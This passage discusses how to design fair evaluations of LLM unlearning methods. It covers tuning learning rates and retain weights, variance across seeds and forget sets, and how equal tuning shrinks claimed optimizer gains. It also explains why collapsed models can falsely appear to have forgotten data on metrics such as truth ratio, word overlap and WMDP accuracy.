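1. Fine-tune three starting models with different random seeds. Draw seven forget sets of 20 authors each, two for tuning and five for the final test, and train a reference model without each set.
2. In each of the six cells, try seven learning rates, each three times the last, and three retain weights. If the best learning rate lies at either end of the range, extend the range.
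3. Before the final test, fix a target probability for the forgotten answers, using the reference models for the two tuning sets. Stop each run when it first reaches the target, and count a run that never does as a failure.
4. Score each model when it stops. Then continue a copy to a fixed number of steps and score it again.

The tuning needs 252 runs and the final test needs 90. At ten minutes a run, the runs take 57 hours on one GPU, plus the time to train the starting and reference models.

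Shkabrii and colleagues sensibly recommend testing learning rates from those that barely change the model to those that reach the forgetting target. SGD will need far higher rates than AdamW. The retain weight needs its own search because the best value depends on the loss. Wang, Han and colleagues settled on 2 for gradient difference and 20 for NPO in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024).

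Tuning runs should be as long as the final ones. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) warns that one-epoch trials give an unreliable signal about the learning rate, which makes sense for gradient ascent because it starts slowly.

The second score shows any later collapse. If gradient difference is fine at the stopping point but later collapses under all three optimizers, while NPO doesn't, the objective is the likely cause. If one optimizer does worse with both losses even after tuning, the optimizer is the likely cause. If all six combinations of loss and optimizer lose about the same utility at equal forgetting, overlap is the best explanation.

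### How many starting models and forget sets

Repeating a run from the same starting model can give a false sense of precision. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers for each task and unlearned from each one ten times. With $I$ starting models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

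$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{start}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{start}}^2$ is the variance due to the starting model and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the variance between runs from the same model. More runs from one model shrink only the second part.

For one method, UNSIR, the variance in accuracy on forgotten images averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between starting models and 22.9 between runs from the same model. Ten runs from one starting model would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one run from each of ten starting models. New starting models can be quick to train, since fine-tuning a one-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes.

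Results also vary with the choice of forget set, as the DualOptim image tests showed. *RULER* (2026), which looks for traces of forgotten data in a model's internal states, repeats its tests with five more forget sets. For one of its measures, the standard deviation between sets was 0.112 when they had at most 12 examples and 0.015 when they had at least 1,000. A privacy request from one person may involve only a handful of examples, so a single test is weak evidence in such cases.

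Results with some bounded losses vary much less between seeds. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that an addition to SimNPO raised its score by 0.100 over three seeds, about thirty times the standard deviation between seeds. The gain is convincing for the task tested, but the result doesn't show how it would vary with the forget set.

### What equal tuning does to claimed gains

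The strongest evidence comes from pretraining, where many papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best ones' speedup shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast, so a weak baseline could account for an entire claimed gain.

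Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training, as the learning rate fell, so a comparison halfway through can pick the wrong one. Other settings need tuning too. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, a sign-based optimizer, and 0.1 for AdamW.

Even when two optimizers are tuned equally, neither may be better on every measure. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tried 23 candidate settings each for Muon and AdamW. Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs on the same amount of data. But its optimizer steps took more than half the training time, and on language AdamW did 3% to 7% better for the same training time. Muon's results also worsened more than AdamW's when the search could try only some of the settings. These models had at most 34 million weights, and a faster implementation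 of Muon could change the timing result.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which tunes the learning rate separately throughout, reports that the better optimizer for fine-tuning also depends on how much data the model saw in pretraining.

Preference training shows the same pattern. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports that after tuning, the alternatives to DPO performed about as well as DPO or worse. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) found that DPO's best learning rate changed with model size and that good settings did not carry over between datasets. The settings with the lowest validation loss often did not have the best benchmark scores. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that unlearning settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another.

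None of these studies tests optimizers under gradient ascent, but they still give reason to distrust small gains there, because the range of workable learning rates can be narrower than in ordinary training and few unlearning papers tune the optimizer as carefully as these studies do.

Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee that they are tuned equally thoroughly. Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 trials to each unlearning method, but the grids they list contain 20 combinations for gradient difference, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for NPO. The grid for gradient difference has five learning rates, while the other two have three each.

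### Which measurements to trust

Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures by training 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 without them, then checking how well each measure separated the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Word overlap with the correct answer scored only 0.79. The truth ratio, which TOFU's forget-quality test relies on, scored highest at 0.95, but it often failed to detect knowledge that came back quickly under relearning.

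Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest exactly, was the best measure overall. It scored 0.92 for separation and was more robust to relearning than the truth ratio. Wang, Han and colleagues had also chosen it after testing five measures against four kinds of attack.

That ranking may not hold for other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied a similar test to a model that handles images and text, and two measures of word overlap ranked highest. When testing robustness, both studies excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, so the robustness scores don't show how the measures behave after a collapse.

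### What a collapsed model can pass by accident

A broken model does very well on any test where a lower score means better forgetting. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used plain gradient ascent on 10% of TOFU and got a model that answered a question by repeating the word "always". It scored 0.00 for the probability of the correct answer, word overlap and an inverted truth ratio, which would normally count as complete forgetting.

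The same measures can fail to detect that a model still produces information that training was meant to remove. After NPO, a model assigned a probability of only 0.06 to the original answer about an author's language, yet it still replied that she writes in English. Li and colleagues therefore had another language model rate how natural the answers were and how much they differed from the original ones.

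Several other tests have the same weakness:

- On four-option questions such as WMDP, a broken model scores about 25%, just like a model that has lost only the hazardous knowledge.
- On the MUSE privacy test, where 0 is ideal, plain ascent scored 17 in the results that Garg and colleagues list, closer to ideal than their own tanh adapter at 35. It had kept none of the retained knowledge.
- A model too damaged to learn normally can appear to resist relearning.

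Subtracting the forget score from the retain score does not solve the problem, because a model that scored zero on everything would get a difference of zero. Chew and colleagues ranked methods this way. From their published scores, plain ascent and NPO both ended with differences within about 1.2 points of zero on both models, so a completely broken model would have ranked about level with them.

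Wang, Han and colleagues have a better solution. They mix the unlearned weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_0$,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

and use the largest $\alpha$ that keeps most of the original score on retained data. Only then do they compare forgetting. For Llama-2-7B with 5% of TOFU to forget, plain ascent had brought extraction strength close to zero. After mixing, it was 0.70, compared with 0.77 before unlearning, so most of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

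At similar retained scores, the better of the two main losses depended on the task. Lower extraction strength means more forgetting:

| Share of TOFU to forget | Before unlearning | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Testing only the 5% task would have favoured NPO, while testing only either of the other two would have favoured gradient difference. This method is best for comparing losses or optimizers, because the mixed models are not the ones that training produced. A model meant for release needs testing without mixing.

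Checking published tables for impossible values can also reveal errors. The MUSE table from Garg and colleagues lists the gradient difference baseline at 109.4 for retained knowledge, on a scale that ends at 100, and 6.7 for privacy. The two numbers were probably swapped. If so, the baseline did badly on both measures, although the table makes it appear to keep everything and pass the privacy test.
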